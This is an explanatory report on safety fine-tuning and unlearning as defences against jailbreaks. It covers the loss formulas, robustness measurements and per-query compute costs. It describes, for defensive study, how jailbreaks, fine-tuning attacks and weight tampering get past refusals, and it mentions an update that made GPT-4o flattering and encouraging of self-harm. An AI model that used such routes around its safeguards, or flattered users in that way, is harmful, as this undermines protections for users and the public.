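# Safety fine-tuning and unlearning as jailbreak defences: inference cost and robustness

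## Jailbreaks, trained-in defences and what an attacker can do

Safety fine-tuning and unlearning are two ways to make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, harder to misuse. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, while unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Developers apply both before the model goes into service. Both change only the numbers inside the model, so nothing extra has to run when a user asks a question.

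That suggests a defended model should need about as much computation to answer a query as an undefended one. This computation is the inference cost, which excludes the one-off computation used in training. Is the inference cost really unchanged? If so, does that imply anything about how well the defence withstands attacks?

### From prompt to answer

A program first cuts the user's prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, where the program combines them with a very large set of numbers called weights. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again to get the next. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds, and the weights stay the same throughout.

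Training sets the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Fine-tuning comes later and adjusts the weights further using a much smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers to copy or replies that human raters have scored.

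Fine-tuning ordinarily changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement. A computer takes as long to multiply by 0.31 as by 0.29, so the compute per token should not change. Training can still change the number of tokens a model generates, by affecting its refusals and its reasoning. A refusal may be one line long, while a "reasoning" model uses extra tokens to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

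A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor to give hints but never the answer to a sum. A pupil who asks for 17 × 24 gets a hint. But when the pupil asks for a short play in which a shopkeeper adds up the bill for 17 boxes at 24 pence each, the tutor writes one in which the shopkeeper announces £4.08. The tutor could still multiply after training, but it had learned to refuse only requests that looked a certain way, and the request for a play looked different.

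Jailbreaks with more harmful aims often work on the same principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harmful requests written in cipher, requests in languages that are rare in training data, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions. Many leading models now resist most of the techniques it lists, though people keep finding new ones.

### Declining and being unable

The main argument for unlearning is that safety fine-tuning teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. An attacker who gets past the refusal can therefore extract that knowledge. Unlearning tries to leave the model unable to help. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as ensuring that even a successful jailbreak has no hazardous knowledge to extract.

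To attempt unlearning, a developer collects two sets of text. The forget set contains examples the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous pathogens. The retain set contains examples the model should handle as it did before, such as general biology. Training then lowers performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch costs far too much for large models, so practical methods all try to approximate that result without it.

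How near they get is in dispute. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the field and distinguish three depths of removal:

- **Behavioural suppression:** the model stops producing the knowledge under ordinary prompts.
- **Representation-level attenuation:** the traces of the knowledge inside the model weaken.
- **True forgetting:** the model matches one that never saw the forget set.

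They judge that models need to truly forget hazardous knowledge, and that none of the three families of methods they review achieves this. If they are right, unlearning differs from refusal training more in its aim than in its effect.

### Defences outside the weights

People rarely use a model directly. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface, content processing and web access. An external defence is part of such a system and runs alongside the model on each query. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. An output classifier, often a second, smaller model, scores the answer before the user sees it. Repeated sampling runs the model several times, for instance on slightly altered copies of the prompt, and compares the answers. All of these add computation to harmless queries as well as harmful ones, though a simple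 filter adds very little.

A trained-in defence lies wholly in the model's weights. Copying only the weights to another computer therefore keeps the model's refusals but leaves any filters behind. A method's label is a poor guide to whether the defence is trained in. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, a technique from the unlearning literature, outperforms the other unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues considered, but it works by putting a filter in front of the model. They leave it out of their tests because it leaves the weights, and any hazardous knowledge in them, unchanged.

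The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine training safeguards, deployment safeguards and later monitoring, so that one layer may catch what another misses. Which layers remain in place depends on what the attacker has access to.

### Three levels of access

| What the attacker has | Trained-in defences | External defences | What the provider can still do |
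| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts only | In place | In place | Monitor use, patch or withdraw the model, close accounts |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | In place at the start, but the attacker's training data can weaken them | In place, if the provider runs them on customers' fine-tuned models | All of the above, and also screen the training data and audit the result |
| The weights | In place until the holder alters the weights | Gone as soon as the holder chooses not to run them | Nothing to copies already downloaded |

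An attacker with **prompt-only access** can type prompts and read the replies, like an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot. Most published tests assume this access, but they differ in how much effort they allow. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows the attacker a single prompt and a single reply, while *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lets the attacker look at the outputs and try again over many queries. The same defence could do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

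Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a customer who can upload data and observe the output but has no direct access to the weights. Fine-tuning still changes the weights that the refusals depend on, so an attacker can use it to weaken them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration of this attack on both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the downloadable Llama-2, so keeping the weights private is not enough to prevent it.

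Providers can filter the uploaded data, train with methods designed to preserve refusals and audit the finished model, and *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) assumes a provider that does all three. A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026 of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. Under the notice, as users quote it in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

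Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Theft would give an attacker the same control over a closed model, though no confirmed public case was known up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. External defences give little protection against an attacker who has the weights. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial for such an attacker to disable.

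Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a model's weights are released. Trained-in defences therefore matter most when attackers can also retrain the model on data that nobody screens.

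The levels also overlap. Most people lack the skill and hardware to remove the refusals from a very large model, but Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. Someone with prompt access to a closed model can likewise study a similar open model for weaknesses and try them on the closed one.

### Measuring robustness

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on several choices, including what counts as harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* uses an automated judge and counts partly harmful answers as successes. It runs 50 prompts for each pairing of a model with a family of attacks, so one prompt moves the rate by two percentage points, and a measured 50% has a margin of error of about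 14 points either way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tests every request in its plain form and again in one or more disguises, which separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's tendency to answer the plain request.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts still succeed about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 50% chance of success in ten attempts then corresponds to a *p* of just under 7%. A test that allowed only one attempt would therefore give a success rate of about 7% for a system that attackers with ten attempts break half the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers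 are only a guide, but a success rate means little unless the number of attempts allowed is also reported.

A model that refuses everything also has a rate of zero, but it is useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, meaning how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a laptop.

A test of unlearning has to measure what knowledge remains in the model, even if the model refuses to answer. The standard test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, so that the test can be public. *ICCU* (2026) describes a smaller version, with 1,273 questions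 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so a fully unlearned model should score 25%, the same as guessing.

Łucki and colleagues count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even where the model would refuse to reply in conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after treatment with RMU, a leading unlearning method. Its margin over guessing fell from 39.4 points to 4.9. Its score on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects that researchers use to check for damage to other knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

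The 25% mark misleads in both directions. *SHRED* (2026) checked how many correct answers share at least one fairly long keyword with the benchmark's forget set. The share was 92.9% in biology but only 46.1% in cybersecurity, and many of the matches were coincidences of vocabulary. A model could therefore lose everything in the cybersecurity forget set and still score well above chance on knowledge it picked up elsewhere. A score of 25% shows only that the model does not favour the right letter when asked directly, not whether an attacker could recover the knowledge.

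When attackers hold the weights, the relevant measure of a defence is tamper resistance, meaning how well it survives changes to the weights, especially further fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, the practical goal is to increase the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs, which researchers can measure in training examples, training steps or computation.

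All of these measures depend on who is attacking. A fixed attack comes from a ready-made list and takes no account of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the specific defence being tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested the same set of defences against both kinds of prompt injection and recorded the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time once the attacker could see the results and revise the attack.

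*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same complaint about jailbreak research, where researchers commonly reuse old prompts that worked on other models. Its adaptive attacks, some automated and some by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. A measured attack success rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and the true rate may be much higher when the test used a fixed list of prompts.

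## How the defences change the weights

Safety fine-tuning and unlearning both adjust a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm runs the model on some training examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly by the developer's chosen standard. The algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The main methods differ in which standard they use.

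A single harmful question helps to show the differences. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, applied most of these methods to two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their training set had 100 harmful questions, one of which asks how a minor in the US could illegally buy a handgun. GPT-4o wrote a refusal to each question, and a model without safety training wrote a harmful answer. The formulas below use these symbols:

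- *x* is the question, *s* is the safe refusal and *h* is the harmful answer.
- P(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives the refusal when it receives the question, and P(*h* | *x*) is the same for the harmful answer.
- P₀ is the corresponding probability in a frozen copy of the model from before the training.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Training uses the logarithm of this probability, which is zero when the probability is 1 and falls towards minus infinity as the answer becomes less likely. Each formula gives the loss for one example, and the algorithm averages it over many.

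### Supervised refusal training

The simplest method trains the model to copy example refusals:

refusal loss = −log P(*s* | *x*)

This loss is high when the refusal is unlikely, so each update makes the refusal more likely. For the handgun question, "I'm" becomes a more likely first token, "sorry" becomes more likely after "I'm", and so on. The harmful answer does not appear in the formula, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100%.

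Safety fine-tuning can lower the probability of a harmful answer almost entirely at the first token. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" 99% of the time will rarely begin with "Here are some steps", but the training may not have changed how it continues after that second opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the answer, which it calls "shallow safety alignment". *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models in the same way. A jailbreak that gets the model past its opening words can therefore produce an answer that the training hardly affected.

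### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. For safety training, the refusal is the better answer and the harmful one is the worse. The loss depends on a margin *m*:

*m* = log(P(*s* | *x*) / P₀(*s* | *x*)) − log(P(*h* | *x*) / P₀(*h* | *x*))

DPO loss = −log σ(*βm*)

The first term of the margin measures how much more likely the refusal has become since training began, and the second does the same for the harmful answer. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) rises from 0 towards 1 as *t* increases, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The developer chooses *β*, a positive number that controls how soon the training eases off.

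Each update raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, with a strength proportional to σ(−*βm*). Once the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's has grown a thousandfold, the update has 0.2% of its initial strength with *β* = 1, but 67% with *β* = 0.1. A small *β* therefore drives the two probabilities much further apart.

DPO's formula rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that both probabilities can fall during training, as long as the worse answer's falls faster, and reports that this happened in a small model, Pythia-410M. DPO might therefore work mostly by making refusals more likely or mostly by making harmful answers less likely.

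### Negative preference optimisation and Safe Unlearning

Many unlearning methods start from gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse:

gradient ascent loss = log P(*h* | *x*)

Lowering this loss makes the harmful answer less likely, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so the updates stay at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and they damage its other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Models trained this way tend to end up producing gibberish. The paper tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the ideal at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply.

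Their alternative, NPO, is DPO with the better answer left out. Writing *r* for P(*h* | *x*) / P₀(*h* | *x*), which is the harmful answer's probability relative to its starting value:

NPO loss = (2/*β*) log(1 + *r*^*β*)

NPO's update points in the same direction as gradient ascent's, but its size is multiplied by 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*). This factor equals 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, so each example stops affecting the weights once the model has unlearned it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, whereas NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. As *β* approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

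NPO lowers the probability of the harmful answer without supplying anything to give instead. Safe Unlearning, the version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues adapted for jailbreak defence, adds a refusal:

Safe Unlearning loss = *α* × NPO loss + *γ* × refusal loss + retain loss

Here *α* and *γ* set the weight of each part, and *α* also absorbs the constant 2/*β*. Without the refusal loss, both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser".

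### RMU and circuit breakers

The methods so far define the loss by the model's output. RMU and circuit breakers define it by the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the formula for RMU:

RMU loss = ‖a(*f*) − *c***u**‖² + *α*‖a(*r*) − a₀(*r*)‖²

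In this formula, *f* is a text from the forget set and *r* is now a text from the retain set. At one chosen layer, a is the activations of the model being trained and a₀ is those of the frozen copy. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far along it the target lies, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two vectors. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards the random target, and the second, weighted by *α*, keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

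After successful training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector whatever the hazardous text is. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes this as collapsing the text's representations to a single point. Dang and colleagues argue mathematically that the collapse lowers the model's confidence about the next token, which would explain why the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Łucki and colleagues observed that the effect resembles a switch, because a hazardous keyword also distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt.

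The size of *c* matters because training fails to bring the activations to the target vector if they are already longer than it. Dang and colleagues found that this made RMU less effective in the middle and later layers, so their variant sets *c* according to the length of the activations. The choice of direction seems to matter less. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* took its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" at a hazardous subject, because this was expected to be more precise than a generic direction, but the method that became popular uses a random direction.

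Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that a random target needed extensive tuning and was not the best choice. They wanted the new activations to be as useless as possible for producing the harmful answer, so they trained them to be orthogonal, or at right angles, to the original ones:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a(*h*), a₀(*h*)))

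The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the loss from pushing them past a right angle, since activations pointing the opposite way would still carry the old information with its sign reversed. A retain loss again penalises changes on harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally.

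Zou and colleagues deleted the questions from the harmful examples and kept the answers, because a model that already refuses harmful questions never produces the activations they wanted to change. Training on the answers alone ties the defence to the harmful text instead of to any way of asking for it.

### The retain loss

All of these methods need a retain loss, a training term meant to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless inputs. For methods that work on outputs, this is usually −log P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is now a harmless question and *y* a helpful answer. RMU and circuit breakers instead penalise changes to the activations on harmless inputs. Refusal training needs a retain loss because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

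Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Safe Unlearning without it. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation that another model grades out of 10, Llama's score fell from 6.78 to 3.23 and Mistral's from 5.55 to 4.13. Their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by only 1.1 and 0.5 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

Unlearning can also cause narrower losses. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 what potassium nitrate is for, a harmless question about a substance that also appears in bomb-making instructions. The original model listed nine uses. After unlearning bomb-making without a retain loss, the model gave a vague warning to follow medical advice. To prevent this, the researchers extracted the substances, objects and other named things from the harmful answers, asked the original model ordinary questions about them, and trained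 the new model to give the same replies.

Choosing the retain text involves a compromise. The early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* took its retain set from Wikipedia, because harmless texts on the unlearned subjects tended to teach the model what it had unlearned. The treated model kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

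A retain loss can also improve forgetting. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 in their TOFU tests, the model came closer to one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. At weights from 2 to 5, the retain loss began to interfere with forgetting.

### What happens to the harmful answer

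Refusal training and unlearning both lead the model to refuse the plain handgun question, but they differ in what the model would write if something made it start answering. One step in the harmful answer recommends a fake ID. Llama gave a token in that step a probability of 41.8% before Safe Unlearning and about one in six million afterwards.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the same effect across all 100 questions using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model gives each token a probability of about 50%. The table shows the perplexity of the harmful answers. "No defence" means the model received further training on harmless conversations only.

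| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Refusal training | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| DPO, large *β* | 2.71 | 82.7 |
| RMU | 31,500 | 9,950 |
| Circuit breakers | 1,950,000 | 21,300 |
| DPO, small *β* | 1,380,000 | 20,300,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1,730,000 | 860,000 |

Refusal training left the harmful answers nearly as predictable as before, as one would expect if the training changes little beyond the opening of an answer. In a 300-token answer, cutting the probability of the first token from 50% to 0.1% raises the perplexity by only about 2%, even though the model would then hardly ever begin that answer. The unlearning methods raised the perplexity by a factor of thousands or more, which requires changes to token probabilities throughout the answer.

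DPO's effect depends on *β*. With a large *β* on Llama, it behaved much like refusal training, and with a small one it suppressed the harmful answers about as strongly as Safe Unlearning did. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore count DPO as an unlearning method when *β* is small enough. However, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that both DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens of its models' replies, while supervised training with suitably augmented data had a more even effect. A method's name is therefore not a reliable guide to how far it changes the rest of the answer, which is the important difference and has to be measured for each model.

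High perplexity means only that the model is very unlikely to produce those particular sentences. The knowledge behind them may remain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge as the unlearned answers. For example, after the models had unlearned an answer that recommended a VPN for piracy, one question asked what legal uses a VPN has. Llama still gave detailed and useful replies to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%. This is good for ordinary users, but it suggests that Safe Unlearning suppressed a harmful use of the facts and left many of the facts in place.

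### Many prompts, one answer

In *Eraser* (April 2024), Lu and colleagues gave an early explanation of why unlearning should resist jailbreaks better than refusal training. They argued that other defences leave knowledge in the model that each new attack can bring back, "resulting in an endless cat-and-mouse game".

The argument for unlearning is that people can disguise a request for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but the instructions themselves are much the same each time. Unlearning only has to suppress the instructions, rather than recognise the requests as refusal training must. Lu and colleagues expected answers to the same question to be so similar that forgetting one would weaken the rest, so they took their harmful answers from a publicly available uncensored model.

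*Eraser* applies gradient ascent to harmful answers, adding random text before and after each question to imitate a jailbreak. Two other terms in the loss keep the model's general knowledge and its existing refusals close to the original model's. To avoid collapse, the gradient ascent stops once the harmful answers are unlikely enough, and training continues on the other two terms.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues later found support for this asymmetry in Llama's activations. Plain harmful questions formed a cluster, but adding a jailbreak moved them into new clusters, away from the questions on which refusal training would have worked. The harmful answers stayed close together however the question was asked. Answers to different harmful questions were also close to each other and separate from harmless answers, which may explain why the unlearning spread to questions outside the training set.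 In an answer to one such question, about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 51% to 0.004%. Zou and colleagues make a similar case for circuit breakers, arguing that the activations that produce a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicits it.

This argument has two problems. First, some harmful requests have no single answer. Two articles denying the scale of a genocide can make entirely different claims, so unlearning one does little to prevent the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still worked involved open-ended requests like this. Second, a model can resist jailbreaks simply because the training has damaged it. Lu and colleagues got good protection by making a model unlearn random data, but its general performance fell, so resistance to attack is weak evidence that a method has removed the right knowledge.

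A third problem is that jailbreaks can reach a harmful answer through weights that unlearning left untouched. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that had already undergone *Eraser* training, and estimated which weights mattered most when it processed plain harmful questions and which mattered most during successful jailbreaks. The two groups barely overlapped in the middle layers and gradually converged only towards the final layers. *Eraser* had blocked only some of the routes through the model that led to the same answer.

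Their own method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning or JPU, repeats three steps:

1. **Find attacks that work now.** Starting from a pool of 200 jailbreak prompts, it keeps those that the current model does not reliably refuse and generates variations on them.
2. **Trace their routes.** Working back from the score for the token "Sure" in the last layer, it estimates how much each connection contributes. It subtracts the connection's contribution on ordinary text and selects the top 5%.
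3. **Retrain those connections.** The loss combines a refusal loss, a penalty for activations that lie far from those typical of safe replies, and a retain loss. Only the retain loss can change weights outside the selected 5%.

The diagnosis relies on estimates of which weights matter, and these estimates can be wrong. An experiment with the method itself supports the diagnosis more directly. When Wang and colleagues selected the same number of weights at random, the defended model was almost as easy to jailbreak as the original, so the traced routes do seem important.

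Despite its name, JPU has no term in its loss that directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer. The loss is closer to that of refusal training on a constantly updated set of jailbreaks, with an added constraint on the activations. JPU loses much of what made unlearning attractive, because the developer must again anticipate how attackers will ask.

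## What each defence costs per query

Safety fine-tuning and unlearning don't change the number of weights in a model, but they can change how many tokens it processes per query. In models that reason before answering, that change can be larger than the total number of tokens processed for a short chatbot reply.

### Counting operations

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this standard approximation to work out what jailbreak attacks cost, and it applies equally to ordinary queries:

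inference cost ≈ 2*N*(*L*ᵢₙ + *L*ₒᵤₜ)

Here *N* is the number of weights, *L*ᵢₙ is the number of tokens in the prompt and *L*ₒᵤₜ is the number the model generates. A model with 8 billion weights that receives a 300-token prompt and gives a 300-token answer uses 2 × 8 billion × 600, or 9.6 trillion, FLOPs (9.6 TFLOPs). A 300-token answer is ordinary, since average answer lengths in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests ranged from about 180 to 320 tokens.

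The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention adds about 1% to the compute for a 600-token exchange, but it roughly doubles the compute for a token 30,000 places into a text. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, in which case *N* should count only that part. Ordinary fine-tuning changes neither the compute for attention nor the number of weights used per token.

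### New values, same number of weights

Developers often fine-tune through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while keeping the original weights fixed. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers this way. Because an adapter adds weights, it seems to be an exception to the rule that fine-tuning leaves *N* unchanged.

Take one block of weights, a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product *BA* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns again, so the developer can add it to the original entry by entry:

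*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The merged matrix *W*′ has the same shape as *W*, so it takes the same number of operations to use. A developer who keeps the adapter separate, perhaps to switch it on and off, needs slightly more computation. *A* and *B* together have 131,072 weights, which adds 0.8% to the 16.8 million in *W*. In the example above, computation would rise from 9.6 TFLOPs to just under 9.7.

Zou and colleagues state that a model with circuit breakers runs "without additional computational burden". This is true of a merged adapter, which adds no operations at inference. In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) also state that training-time defences add no overhead at inference, but they make the same claim about system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. A 200-token system prompt would add 3.2 TFLOPs to the example, increasing its compute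 by a third, unless the provider stores and reuses the intermediate results.

### The one-off cost of training

Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. Processing the token takes 2*N* FLOPs, as in inference, and working backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight takes about 4*N* more. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, as much as answering 50,000 queries. Spread over a million queries, this adds 0.48 TFLOPs to each, or 5%.

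The size of the model cancels out of this percentage, because *N* appears in both the training cost and the inference cost:

training cost ÷ inference cost = 3*D* / (*Q* × *L*)

*D* is the number of training tokens, *Q* is the number of queries the model will answer, and *L* is the number of tokens per query. Training that adds 0.005% to the compute a service uses to answer a billion queries would take five times as much compute as answering 10,000 queries for a research group.

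Actual training runs have been about this small. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers for 150 updates of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip. The chip's peak speed is 312 TFLOPs per second, so the run used at most 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the compute of about 39,000 queries of the kind above. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that teaching direct refusals to a model with 32 billion weights took 10 minutes on eight newer chips. Training the same model on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with long reasoning, took 47% longer.

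The figure of 6*N* is somewhat low for DPO, NPO and circuit breakers, which compare the model with a frozen copy of itself. Unless the developer computes the copy's outputs in advance, running it raises the compute to about 8*N* per token and the 5% in the example to 6.7%. The calculation also omits the compute used to prepare the training data, test the result and repeat failed runs. This may well exceed the compute for the final run, but neither grows with the number of queries.

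### What external defences add

SmoothLLM, an external defence based on repeated sampling, makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly alters 10% of each, runs the model on all ten and takes a majority vote on whether the request is harmful. Ten full runs of the example query use 96 TFLOPs, compared with 9.6 for a single run.

Goren and colleagues compare several external defences by the number of extra model runs each needs. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. AutoDefense uses a discussion among several language-model agents to judge whether an answer is harmful, while Self-Defense uses the original model for this judgement. The perplexity filter checks for prompts that are improbable as text. AlignTree, Goren and colleagues' own defence, applies a small classifier to the model's activations.

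An earlier version of *AlignTree* (2025) gives running times in an appendix. The table shows the counts beside the times for Llama-3.1-8B, which are multiples of the time without a defence. PIQA and ARC are sets of harmless questions about everyday physics and school science, and PAIR is a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Defence | Extra model | Extra runs | Time, PIQA | Time, ARC | Time, PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
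| AutoDefense | Yes | 20 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| SmoothLLM | No | 10 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Self-Defense | No | 2 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama Guard | Yes | 2 | – | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | No | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AlignTree | No | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The run counts are not a reliable guide to inference cost. Goren and colleagues write that Self-Defense doubles inference cost, which would mean one extra run rather than two. By the formula, even one full run is an overestimate in the example, because checking a 300-token answer and replying "yes" or "no" takes about 4.8 TFLOPs, half as much as the original query. The 20 runs for AutoDefense are hard to reconcile with the three agents in the appendix. SmoothLLM's ten runs might replace the original run, for a total of 96 TFLOPs, or be added to it, for a total of 106.

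Counting runs also ignores the size of the model. Llama Guard's two runs are presumably one check of the prompt and another of the prompt and answer together, for a total of 900 tokens. A guard model with 1 billion weights would need 1.8 TFLOPs to process them, adding 19% to the example query. One with 8 billion weights would need 14.4 TFLOPs, more than the query itself. Model size matters in the same way for commercial filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

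The running times also have problems. SmoothLLM's ten runs took between 1.9 and 26 times as long as no defence. The highest ratio comes from PIQA, where the undefended model finished 100 questions in 16 seconds, so its answers must have been very short. The scrambled copies may have led to longer answers. The measurements are also noisy. AlignTree took 37 seconds on the ARC questions in one appendix table and 60 seconds in another, so differences smaller than a factor of two mean little. However, AlignTree should still be faster than no defence on jailbreak prompts, because a blocked prompt gets no answer.

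Some external defences add almost no computation. Zou and colleagues tested a probe, a tiny classifier that checks the model's activations at every token and stops the answer if they look harmful. The larger of their two designs had layers of 64 and 32 units, or about 264,000 weights for activations of 4,096 numbers. Running it adds roughly 0.003% to the computation per token in a model with 8 billion weights. Trained-in defences need much less computation than repeated sampling or a large guard model, but only negligibly less than a probe.

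### Computation, delay and price

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because the chip and software can change running time by orders of magnitude even when the computation is the same. They suggest that time, energy and price can each be calculated by multiplying FLOPs by a conversion factor, so defences should rank the same on all of these measures. That holds only if the factor is the same for every defence, and SmoothLLM's running times suggest it isn't.

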